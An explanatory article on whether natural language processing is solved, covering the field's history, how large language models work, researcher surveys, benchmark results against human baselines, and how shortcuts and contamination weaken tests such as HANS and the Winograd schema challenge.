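# Is natural language processing a solved problem?

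## What would it mean to solve natural language processing?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the attempt to make computers read, write, translate and converse in human languages. The word "natural" sets English or Hindi apart from programming languages. Hockenmaier (2026) describes NLP in *Natural Language Processing* as primarily an engineering discipline, funded from the beginning mainly through commercial and intelligence work. It overlaps with computational linguistics, the scientific study of language by computational means, and many researchers work in both.

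For most of the history of natural language processing, systems plainly fell short of people. Large language models (LLMs) now match or beat people on most of the field's classic tests. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers disagree about whether the success of LLMs means the problem is solved. Some of the disagreement is about facts about the systems, but a good deal of it is about what "solved" means.

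### The tasks

NLP researchers organise their work around tasks, each with its own data and scoring rule. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024) separates tasks that serve users directly, such as translation, from narrower ones that isolate one aspect of the language system, such as coreference.

| Task | What the system has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Express a text in another language | Turn "it's raining cats and dogs" into a French sentence about heavy rain, with no animals in it |
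| Question answering | Answer from a text or from stored knowledge | Given "the bridge opened in 1932, nine years after work began", say when work began |
| Inference between sentences | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | "Ana walked the poodle" implies "Ana walked a dog" |
| Coreference | Find the expressions that stand for the same thing | In "the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", link "they" to the councilmen |
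| Summarising | Shorten a text and keep its main points | Reduce a court ruling to who won and why |
| Dialogue | Reply sensibly over several turns | Book the right day when a customer says "today, I mean tomorrow" |

The coreference example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If "advocated" replaces "feared", then "they" most likely means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests. Hockenmaier lists this kind of ambiguity as one difficulty. Another is that a few words are very common and an unbounded number are rare, so any system keeps encountering words it has little data on. Speakers also leave much unsaid. For example, a recommendation letter that praises only the candidate's punctuality implies a poor opinion of the candidate.

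### From rules to language models

The first NLP programs, a grammatical parser and a translation experiment by IBM and Georgetown University, date from the mid-1950s. For decades afterwards, programmers wrote their rules by hand. The best-known result is Winograd's SHRDLU (1970). A user typed English commands and questions to a simulated robot that moved blocks around a table, and the program could work out which block "it" referred to. SHRDLU could do this because the table held only a few objects. Hand-written rules were hard to extend to ordinary text and gave no principled way to choose between two readings of a sentence.

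Statistical methods supplied one. Around 1990 a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek and Bob Mercer began to learn translation from texts that already existed in two languages, such as the debates of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence F, their approach looks for the English sentence E that maximises

P(F | E) × P(E)

By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable English sentence given the French one. The factor P(F | E) is higher when the English is faithful to the French, and P(E) is higher when the English is fluent. P(E) is a *language model*, which assigns probabilities to strings of words. Claude Shannon had defined such models in 1948. Those of the 1990s estimated each word's probability from roughly the two to six words before it. Linguistic theory had little part in any of this. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026)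 repeats a remark that a team leader reportedly made in the 1980s: "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves."

Neural networks became the dominant approach during the 2010s. They represent words as vectors (lists of numbers), with words of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. Early results were modest. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes a 2011 network, state of the art at the time, that wrote of a wild "pasteured with consistent street forests". Such recurrent networks read one word at a time and had to compress everything they had read into a summary of fixed size. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which doesn't need that summary and is the design behind almost all current LLMs. Google's BERT followed in 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT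 on 30 November 2022.

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about those years. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his students' dissertation topics and felt he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. The classical tasks seemed to him to be "done." Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he had not realised what such a model could do with enough data.

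### How a large language model works

Text enters an LLM as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", though a linguist would split it differently. The tokenizer replaces these tokens with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, and the model then looks up a vector for each number.

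A stack of layers revises these vectors. The central operation is *attention*, through which each position in the text draws on the others. In a model that generates text, position i takes a weighted average over itself and everything before it:

output(i) = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i

Here v(j) is a vector that the model computes from position j, and the weights a(i,j) are positive and add up to 1. The weights depend on the text, so the model can give a relevant word a large weight even if it appeared much earlier. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

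In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters on a huge corpus so that it gives a high probability to the actual next token. The error for each token is −log P(token | preceding tokens). With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 for a token the model gave probability 0.5, and about 4.6 for one it gave 0.01. This error falls fairly regularly as models and corpora grow, and a formula fitted to this relation is called a *scaling law*. To write text, the system picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it, and runs the model again.

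A pretrained model continues text, which isn't always helpful. As Popescu-Belis notes, GPT-3 had not learned that an answer should follow a question; it might rephrase the question instead. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls such models "lousy conversationalists" despite their enormous knowledge. Developers address this with *post-training*. They first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then collect people's ratings of its outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use the predictions as a reward. More recently, they have added training on problems with checkable answers. Many current systems are *reasoning models*, trained to write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each step goes back into the input, so later steps can build on it.

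Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "just autocomplete" is a poor description, partly because post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. The phrase fits the pretraining objective, but a deployed product may also search documents, call other programs and feed their results back to the model. A test score therefore measures the whole set-up, including the tools and instructions, and two products built on one base model can get different results on the same test, one passing and the other failing.

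### Four standards of "solved"

The least demanding standard is task performance. A system meets it if it scores as well as people do on tasks like those in the table. The score to match is the *human baseline*, which is people's score on the same items under stated conditions. Callison-Burch's "done" is a judgment about task performance.

Reliability also requires the same quality on odd wordings, unfamiliar subjects, and *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text or annotated data to learn from. At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, Ed Hovy compared LLMs to a self-driving car that "just crashes regularly", according to *Conference Report ACL 2025* (2025). An average score can hide such failures. A system that gets 97 out of 100 answers right may outperform a typical clerk but still be of little use if nobody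 can tell which three are wrong.

A system can do well on a task and still be unreliable. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests that Tomer Ullman ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023. In a classic story from psychology, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed stories of this type. Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, and in many of these cases the model answered wrongly. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a 2025 study found that spelling out what transparency implies removes many of these errors. The result should therefore not be read as a fact about current models, but a reliability standard is meant to catch systems that pass a familiar version of a problem and fail a slightly changed one.

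Understanding of meaning is harder to define. In Hockenmaier's account, a system that accurately understands language can correctly infer the meaning and structure of any utterance. Many critics also want *grounding*, a connection between words and what they are about, through perception, action or contact with speakers. Two early programs show how different grounding can be from performance. ELIZA, the first chatbot (1966), turned users' own sentences back into questions, and people credited it with knowledge and insight that it did not have. SHRDLU would fail every modern test, but it has a better claim to meaning than ELIZA because, inside its tiny world, the word "block" was tied to objects that the program could locate and move.

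The last standard is an explanation of how language works. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with a story about two friends in 1968. Norm works on theories of the structure that all languages share, and Claudette wants to build a machine that talks. Both expect that his theories, if right, will help her build it. By 2025 she has the machine, and its architecture seems to have nothing to do with his theories. Popescu-Belis argues that anyone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, whereas people have built chatbots without learning much about how human minds process language. On that judgement, current LLMs meet the task standard but fail the explanatory one. Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful. They think the models already give important evidence about what a learner can pick up from text, though they agree that a language model is not a complete theory of language. Engineers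 can fairly reply that explanation was never their goal, but it is a goal of computational linguistics.

### Why tests stand in for understanding

When a system processes text, it produces other text or a label, and an observer can check whether that output is right. There is no agreed way to inspect directly whether the system understands the text. Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence in 1950, but NLP came to rely on tests for more practical reasons. US government programmes and academic workshops began to organise shared tasks, in which every team trained its system on the same annotated texts and then ran it on texts that had been held back. A scoring rule compared the output with human annotations. A fixed set of test items with such a rule is called a *benchmark*.

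This made systems comparable, and work on large amounts of real text made them more robust. Hockenmaier thinks it helped progress on the whole, but that it also led researchers to treat any rise in a score as a contribution and to neglect rare constructions from which linguists might have learned something.

A benchmark can stand in for understanding only if it has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. *Shortcuts* weaken this validity because patterns in the test items can yield right answers without the ability. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, weakens it too. A benchmark can also reach *saturation*, when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The names can also mislead. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language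 Models*, revive the phrase "wishful mnemonics", from a 1976 critique of AI research, for terms like "understanding" in this literature. Lin proposes describing in functional terms which tasks a system performs reliably, without referring to beliefs and desires. That is sound practice for anyone who buys or regulates these systems, but it does not resolve the question of meaning.

### What researchers believe

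The best survey of opinion inside the field, the NLP Community Metasurvey, predates ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, collected in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two ACL publications in the preceding three years, about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans were over-represented, at 58% of respondents against 35% of ACL members.

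Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The percentages exclude respondents who took no side.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
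| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | Well below the true figure |
| Text-only tests can in principle measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how the field ought to use the word, so the near-even split may partly reflect different definitions. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Agreement in the whole sample rose to 67% for models with access to images or other non-text data. Researchers also believed that enthusiasm for scaling was nearly three times as common among their colleagues as it was. Later events have not clearly settled the question of scale, which did far more than most respondents expected, because today's systems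 also depend on post-training methods that were new or did not exist in 2022.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues collected complete survey answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems built on similar technology would be. About 56% of students called the current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers did not. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, with 86% disagreeing.

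In the same survey, 36% ticked "understanding" as something that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues read this as a shift since the even split of 2022. The comparison is weak because the 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could do in principle, while the 2025 question was about existing products. Leaving a box blank also doesn't amount to asserting that a system understands. The answers are nearly two years old, which is a long time for this technology.

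Individual researchers still disagree. Anna Rogers, a co-author of the 2025 survey, told Quanta Magazine that she was not worried about the future of NLP because "I don't think we've actually solved the problem." Lupyan holds that LLMs have learned to use language and that linguists should admit it. Philip Resnik called the state of the field a "success catastrophe" in a keynote to the ACL in July 2026, according to the summary in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*. He complained that the commercial success of LLMs had pushed aside the study of language as language. Resnik and Lupyan could both be right, since Lupyan is judging what the machines can do and Resnik is judging what their builders have learned.

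## Which language tasks can machines now do as well as people?

The strongest argument that NLP is solved comes from task performance. Researchers kept building tests that were easy for people and hard for machines, and systems kept outscoring people on them, often within about two years. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows similar results for oddly worded questions, unstated meanings and casual conversation. Each task once needed its own system, but one general model now handles all of them.

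### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, published a reading test of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) wrote the questions, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The scoring rule, F1, gives credit for partial overlap. If P is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system found, then

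F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, "spring rain" in place of "heavy spring rain" has P = 1 and R = 2/3, which gives a score of 0.8, or 80 on the usual 100-point scale.

The best model in the original SQuAD paper scored 51.0, and people scored 86.8, an estimate that later rose to about 91. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a harder reading test in response, reported that the strongest published system had reached 77.8 by November 2016. BERT passed the human score in 2018. A second version of SQuAD added questions that the passage does not answer, and systems reached the human score on that version in less than a year.

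GLUE, from 2018, averages the scores on nine English tasks, including inference between sentences. The best simple baseline scored 63.7, OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8, and BERT scored 80.2. By July 2019 the top score was 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced a replacement in *SuperGLUE*, choosing eight tasks beyond the systems of the time that most college-educated English speakers could do. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in machine learning. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded an average of 90.3 on the new benchmark for Microsoft's DeBERTa, another pretrained transformer in the line of BERT.

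| Benchmark | Released | Human score | A system above it | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 91.2 | 93.2 (BERT) | October 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 89.45 | 89.47 | March 2019 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 87.1 | 88.4 (XLNet) | July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 90.3 (DeBERTa) | By March 2021 |

The human scores are less reliable than the machine scores. *NewsQA* measured people on SQuAD with a different method and reported a score of 80.7, while SQuAD's creators had reported 90.5. By the lower figure, systems were already within three points of people in 2016. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that for six of the SuperGLUE tasks, crowdworkers practised on 30 examples and then answered 100 random test items, and the benchmark's creators took the majority vote of five workers as the human answer. A score near 90%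 on 100 items has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over eight tasks of that size would reduce the error to about 1 point, still twice DeBERTa's lead.

So the 2021 result is better understood as rough parity with briefly trained crowdworkers than as superhuman reading. The exact margin soon mattered less, as many more systems followed. By September 2022, *Beyond rating scales* counted 20 models above human performance on standard tests of this kind.

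### Awkwardly worded questions

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The show's clues are statements, often convoluted, that use puns and misdirection to obscure the question. Watson ran on ninety servers and had separate components for identifying the type of answer required, parsing the clue's syntax and weighing the evidence.

Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, tested Qwen2.5-14B, a general model that fits in a 9 GB file, on the same task. It had to answer all 529,939 clues from 41 seasons, and it got 67.0% right. The scoring rule compared its wording with the official answer, so some correct replies were marked wrong. Watson got 75.4% of all its contest clues right, and 94.1% of those it chose to answer. The comparison is only approximate because the clues were different.

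Qwen2.5 may have seen the clues in training, since they are easy to find online. Noever and McKee therefore looked separately at 8,950 clues that aired after its training data ended, and accuracy fell only to 65%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% on a sample of 300 older clues and 95% on 300 newer ones. The Claude result is weaker evidence against memorisation, because the clues were divided by Qwen2.5's cutoff date and a later model could have seen some of the newer ones.

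Noever and McKee conclude that a general model can now comprehend clues without the extensive engineering IBM needed. Their main evidence is that a clue's dollar value, the show's difficulty rating, barely predicts accuracy. The model got 71% of easy clues and 64% of hard ones. This is suggestive, but dollar value also reflects how obscure the fact is. A more direct test would present the same facts in both plain and convoluted wording. Still, the model has no component for parsing clues, and it could hardly answer two thirds of them without usually understanding what they mean.

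The 14B model was worse at manipulating symbols. It scored 88% on science clues but 58% on wordplay, which includes anagrams and hidden words, probably in part because LLMs read tokens rather than letters. In a smaller sample, a 32B model raised the science score from 87% to 93% but the wordplay score only from 53% to 55%. These models are all small by current standards, though. Opus 4.8 missed only about 12 of its 300 older clues, which leaves little room for weakness across a whole category.

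### Meanings that a sentence leaves unstated

Someone who "left the bank after talking with a friend" walked out of a building, but someone who "left the bank at the age of sixty" probably quit a job, although the sentence never mentions one. Linguists who work on *frame semantics* say that in each case the verb evokes a different frame, or package of background knowledge.

*FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests whether LLMs fill in this background. Each item asks which of two sentences describes a situation, such as a person quitting a job. The model can answer with either sentence, both or neither. GPT-5 wrote the sentences from frame dictionaries compiled by linguists, and native speakers checked the sentences. The scores below are for models in reasoning mode.

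| | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| People | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 | 60.7 |

The human score comes from just three annotators per language and is probably too high, which would make the machines look worse by comparison. Yano and Sasano kept only the items that at least two of the three had answered correctly, then scored the same three people on those items. GPT-5 may also have written items that suit LLMs. A set of 100 items written by Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a similar pattern, but this doesn't fully remove the concern, since Gemini is an LLM too.

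The remaining errors mostly involve fine distinctions. When asked which sentence describes the speaker getting hurt, the largest Qwen and Gemma models chose both "I grazed the wall with my knee" and "I grazed my knee on the wall". Only the second is correct under the benchmark. But the speaker was rounding a corner too fast in both sentences, and a reader could reasonably suspect that the knee was hurt in the first one too. In roughly three quarters of their errors on the English items, these two models accepted both sentences, and they rarely picked only the wrong one.

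### Conversation

In the standard version of Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games, played with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. All the LLMs were instructed to convince the interrogator that they were human, and some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

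A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. At 50%, interrogators do no better than chance.

| System | Persona | Time limit | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 min | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 min | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 min | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 min | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 5 min | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 min | 21% |
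| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 min | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 min | 56% |
| ELIZA | – | 15 min | 17% |

Careless interrogators would also produce a rate near 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, as a check. Interrogators usually recognized it as a machine, so they could tell a machine from a person. The complaint that five minutes is too short doesn't apply to the 15-minute games, which had nearly three times as many messages. GPT-4.5's 73% means that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Jones and Bergen suggest that it fitted people's expectations of a human better than many humans do, and they note that, unlike the human players, it had been told to act like a slangy 19-year-old.

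Without the persona, the models did not reliably pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems a sound defence of the result, but it also means that the models of that time needed instructions on how to seem human.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt from the description of the experiment that human players received, then ran the test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is too small to show that Finns cannot tell the model from a person at all, since the results are also compatible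 with judges being right about two thirds of the time. Judges who relied on linguistic cues, such as colloquial word forms or a missing comma, were wrong more often than right. Probing for known weaknesses of LLMs worked better.

These tests mostly measure small talk. It came up in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, while interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The tests also leave out speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges listening to English thought human speakers were human 86.7% of the time and thought the best speech system was human 37.8% of the time. In Chinese, the figures were 70.0% and 36.6%. Several of the systems in that test, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

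### A 2023 list of unsolved problems

Six months after ChatGPT launched, PhD students were asking what was left for them to work on. In *Has It All Been Solved?*, Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023) responded with 14 research areas and 45 directions that LLMs did not solve. The 22 co-authors, all from one lab at the University of Michigan, wanted topics that could fill a thesis on a university budget. They left out tasks where LLMs merely lagged, including question answering and summarising. The list is therefore a fair check on what informed people thought was out of reach for LLMs.

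The entry on complex reasoning is the most outdated. Ignat and colleagues wrote that LLMs often made obvious mistakes in numerical and logical problems, even after training on correct demonstrations. Two years later, as Keller and Eisenmann note, LLMs performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A related problem on the list remains open: how to define reasoning and test for it when the test may be in the training data.

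Models have also become much better at combining text with images and sound. In 2023, many models that handled one type of input outperformed models that handled several. Many of the most powerful LLMs now take in and produce images, audio or video. On FrameBench, models with image training usually beat the text-only models they were built on. For instance, with reasoning turned on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 92.5 and its image-trained version scored 96.3. Other differences in training could explain some of that gain.

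Ignat and colleagues also complained that models worked better in some languages than in others. That gap is now small for the strongest models in the larger languages. On FrameBench, GPT-5 scored about 3 points lower in Japanese than in English and Gemma 4 31B scored no lower, while the weaker GPT-5 nano scored nearly 10 points lower. Japanese has far more text online than most languages, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models handle the languages that worried Ignat and colleagues most.

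Knowledge of particular cultures has improved less evenly and can lag well behind reading ability. Qwen3.5-27B scored 97.3 on the Japanese FrameBench but only 59.1 on JamC-QA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge specific to Japan. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on JamC-QA.

Machines are nowhere near learning language from as little data as children do. Qwen2.5's developers trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 190,000 years to hear at three tokens a second. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, have found artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts and circuits that carry out several steps of reasoning. But Keller and Eisenmann judge that the field is still far from its goal of explaining everything LLMs do.

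The list is now more useful as advice to PhD students than as a guide to what machines cannot do. It was too pessimistic about abilities that developers could train for directly, and more accurate where the obstacle was scarce data or a lack of explanation. Some of its areas, such as ethics and interpretability, are about studying and governing language models, so better models would not remove them from the list and might make them more urgent.

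### Cost, speed and structured output

Matthew Honnibal, who created the NLP software library spaCy, argued in 2023 that a specialised system may be a better choice than an LLM even for a task the LLM can do. He said the specialised system is cheaper and faster, and returns structured output, such as a table of names and dates, that other software can use directly.

The point about structure is now much weaker, because software can restrict an LLM as it writes by ruling out, at each step, any token that would break the required format. Yano and Sasano used this method to get clean multiple-choice answers from their models. It guarantees the format of an answer but not its correctness.

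Cost and speed still matter, but less than they did. The *Jeopardy!* run took about 4.6 hours on a single workstation-class graphics processor, or roughly 32 clues a second, with a median wait of 0.83 seconds per clue. That is fast enough for many products, but at the same rate 100 million short texts would take more than a month. A small classifier that does only one job can be far quicker. The models that match people are also not the cheapest. Qwen2.5-14B got about two thirds of the clues right, while Opus 4.8 got nearly all of them, and Qwen3.5-4B needed its slower reasoning mode to raise its score on the English FrameBench from 81.1 to 95.5.

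The choice between large and small models is also less stark than it was, since developers can use a large model's outputs to train a small one for a single job, a method called *distillation*. Honnibal's advice therefore still holds for high-volume work with narrow, stable requirements. But his advice concerns which system to deploy, and a company may pick a small classifier to save money even when an LLM could do the task.

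## Does a high benchmark score show understanding?

The scores in the previous section describe how systems did on particular sets of items. Concluding that a system can read because it scored 90 on a reading test assumes that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use imperfect instruments like questionnaires to study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that anyone who relies on an LLM is in a similar position. Users care whether it can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

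Schools also assume that students who score well on an exam understand the material. This is usually safe, because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways and teachers write questions to catch those misunderstandings. A machine may get the right answer without understanding, using a method no exam writer thought of.

### A shortcut in sentence inference

Much of the early evidence that systems can score well without understanding comes from inference between sentences. The standard training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a system has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT got 84% of the test pairs right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that BERT and other systems were following a much simpler rule, answering "implied" whenever every word of the second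 sentence also appeared in the first.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | Word-overlap rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Implied | Implied |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not implied | Implied |

Training on MNLI does little to push systems beyond this rule. Among the training pairs with full word overlap, 2,158 support the rule and only 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a second crude rule can handle those.

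To distinguish using the rule from having the ability, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. On passive sentences like the ones above, BERT got 100% right where the rule works and 0% where it fails. Guessing would have given 50%, so 0% is strong evidence that BERT was behaving as the rule predicts.

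McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs, which they built from the same sentence templates as HANS without repeating any of its pairs. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after. The HANS rows cover the third of HANS that tests general word overlap; the rest of HANS tests narrower versions of the rule.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 84.1% | 84.4% |
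| HANS pairs where word overlap gives the right answer | 95% | 100% |
| HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer | 16% | 100% |

The MNLI score hardly changed, so the ordinary test could not show whether a system relied on the shortcut or had learned to avoid it, at least on sentences of these types.

The retrained BERT may not have learned what a passive means. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training. When the training included the misleading passives but not the straightforward ones, BERT got 0% of the straightforward ones right. It had apparently learned that a passive first sentence never implies the second, which is another shortcut. But it got 100% on simple swaps ("the senators mentioned the artist" and "the artist mentioned the senators") when those were left out, so some of what it learned did carry over.

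McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed, but training on MNLI never required the model to use it.

### How researchers detect shortcuts and contamination

HANS depended on someone guessing the shortcut in advance. An easier method is to delete information that the task requires and see whether the score falls. In 2018, two groups gave systems only the second sentence of each inference pair. McCoy and colleagues note that accuracy stayed far above chance, which means that systems could predict many answers from the wording of the second sentence alone.

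Researchers can also change the wording of an item and keep its meaning. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 article by the journalist Ananya, describes such an experiment by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues. They took inference items that six LLMs had answered correctly and reworded the second sentence, for example from "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face". On items from outside the training data, the models changed 58% of their decisions in the worst case. A system that follows meaning should change very few.

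A related approach keeps the task but changes one of its rules. GPT-4 could add numbers like 27 and 62 in base 10. It did much worse on such problems in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, though still better than chance. The drop suggests that familiarity with base 10 accounted for part of the original score, but not necessarily all of it. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9.

Contamination can ruin even a test that has no shortcuts. Benchmarks are online, and developers train LLMs on much of the web. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in GPT-4's training data. Researchers can search a public corpus for test items, but most training corpora are secret, so outsiders usually have to rely on new items, as Noever and McKee did with recent *Jeopardy!* clues.

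However, new test items do not protect against shortcuts if people write them the same way as the old ones. The word-overlap rule worked on the MNLI test pairs even though BERT had never seen them.

### The Winograd schema challenge

The best-known attempt to design a test without shortcuts began in 2010, when Hector Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, which relies on human judges and rewards deception. He started from Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, in which changing one verb changes whom "they" refers to. He published the full proposal with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with three co-authors, describes both the design and what went wrong.

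Levesque's standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. To choose correctly, a reader seems to need to know that an object must be smaller than its container. Other schemas draw on knowledge about gratitude, or about what someone can see from behind a pillar.

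Several rules were meant to prevent shortcuts. Levesque excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. He also excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. Any strategy that ignores the special word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right half the time, while people score about 95%.

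Writing schemas was slow. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences, of which most researchers use the first 273. The only formal contest, held in 2016, had a qualifying round of 60 similar pronoun problems, mostly from published texts. The best of six entries scored 58%. In 2018, systems based on BERT still did no better on a version of the schemas than a program that always gave the most common answer.

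Researchers then beat the challenge within about a year. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019 by further training a pretrained language model on pronoun problems. Another group reached 90.1% by November.

Several people had predicted that the challenge would be solved without the progress this was supposed to signal. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan and colleagues concede that these critics were right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense.

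Part of the explanation is that some schemas broke the rules because word association was enough to solve them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. A 2018 analysis found 37 such sentences among the 273, or 13.6%, but these cannot account for the whole result. A system that got 90.1% right made 27 errors, and even if all 27 were among the other 236 sentences, it would have scored 89% on those.

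Less obvious clues probably helped as well. Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the schemas so that they no longer made sense and people would have had no basis for an answer. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that had scored above 80% on the originals in some set-ups, still got at least 60% right. Contamination is also possible. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Cheung (2024) cite an estimate that up to 30% of the schemas may be in the training data of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and of other systems. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and kept them unpublished, so they would be a useful check.

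Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to fix the test with WinoGrande, released in 2019. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a program discarded those that a fairly simple method could solve. Systems that had matched people on the original schemas did much worse on the new ones. Two years later, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, the best systems scored close to 90%, compared with 94% for people.

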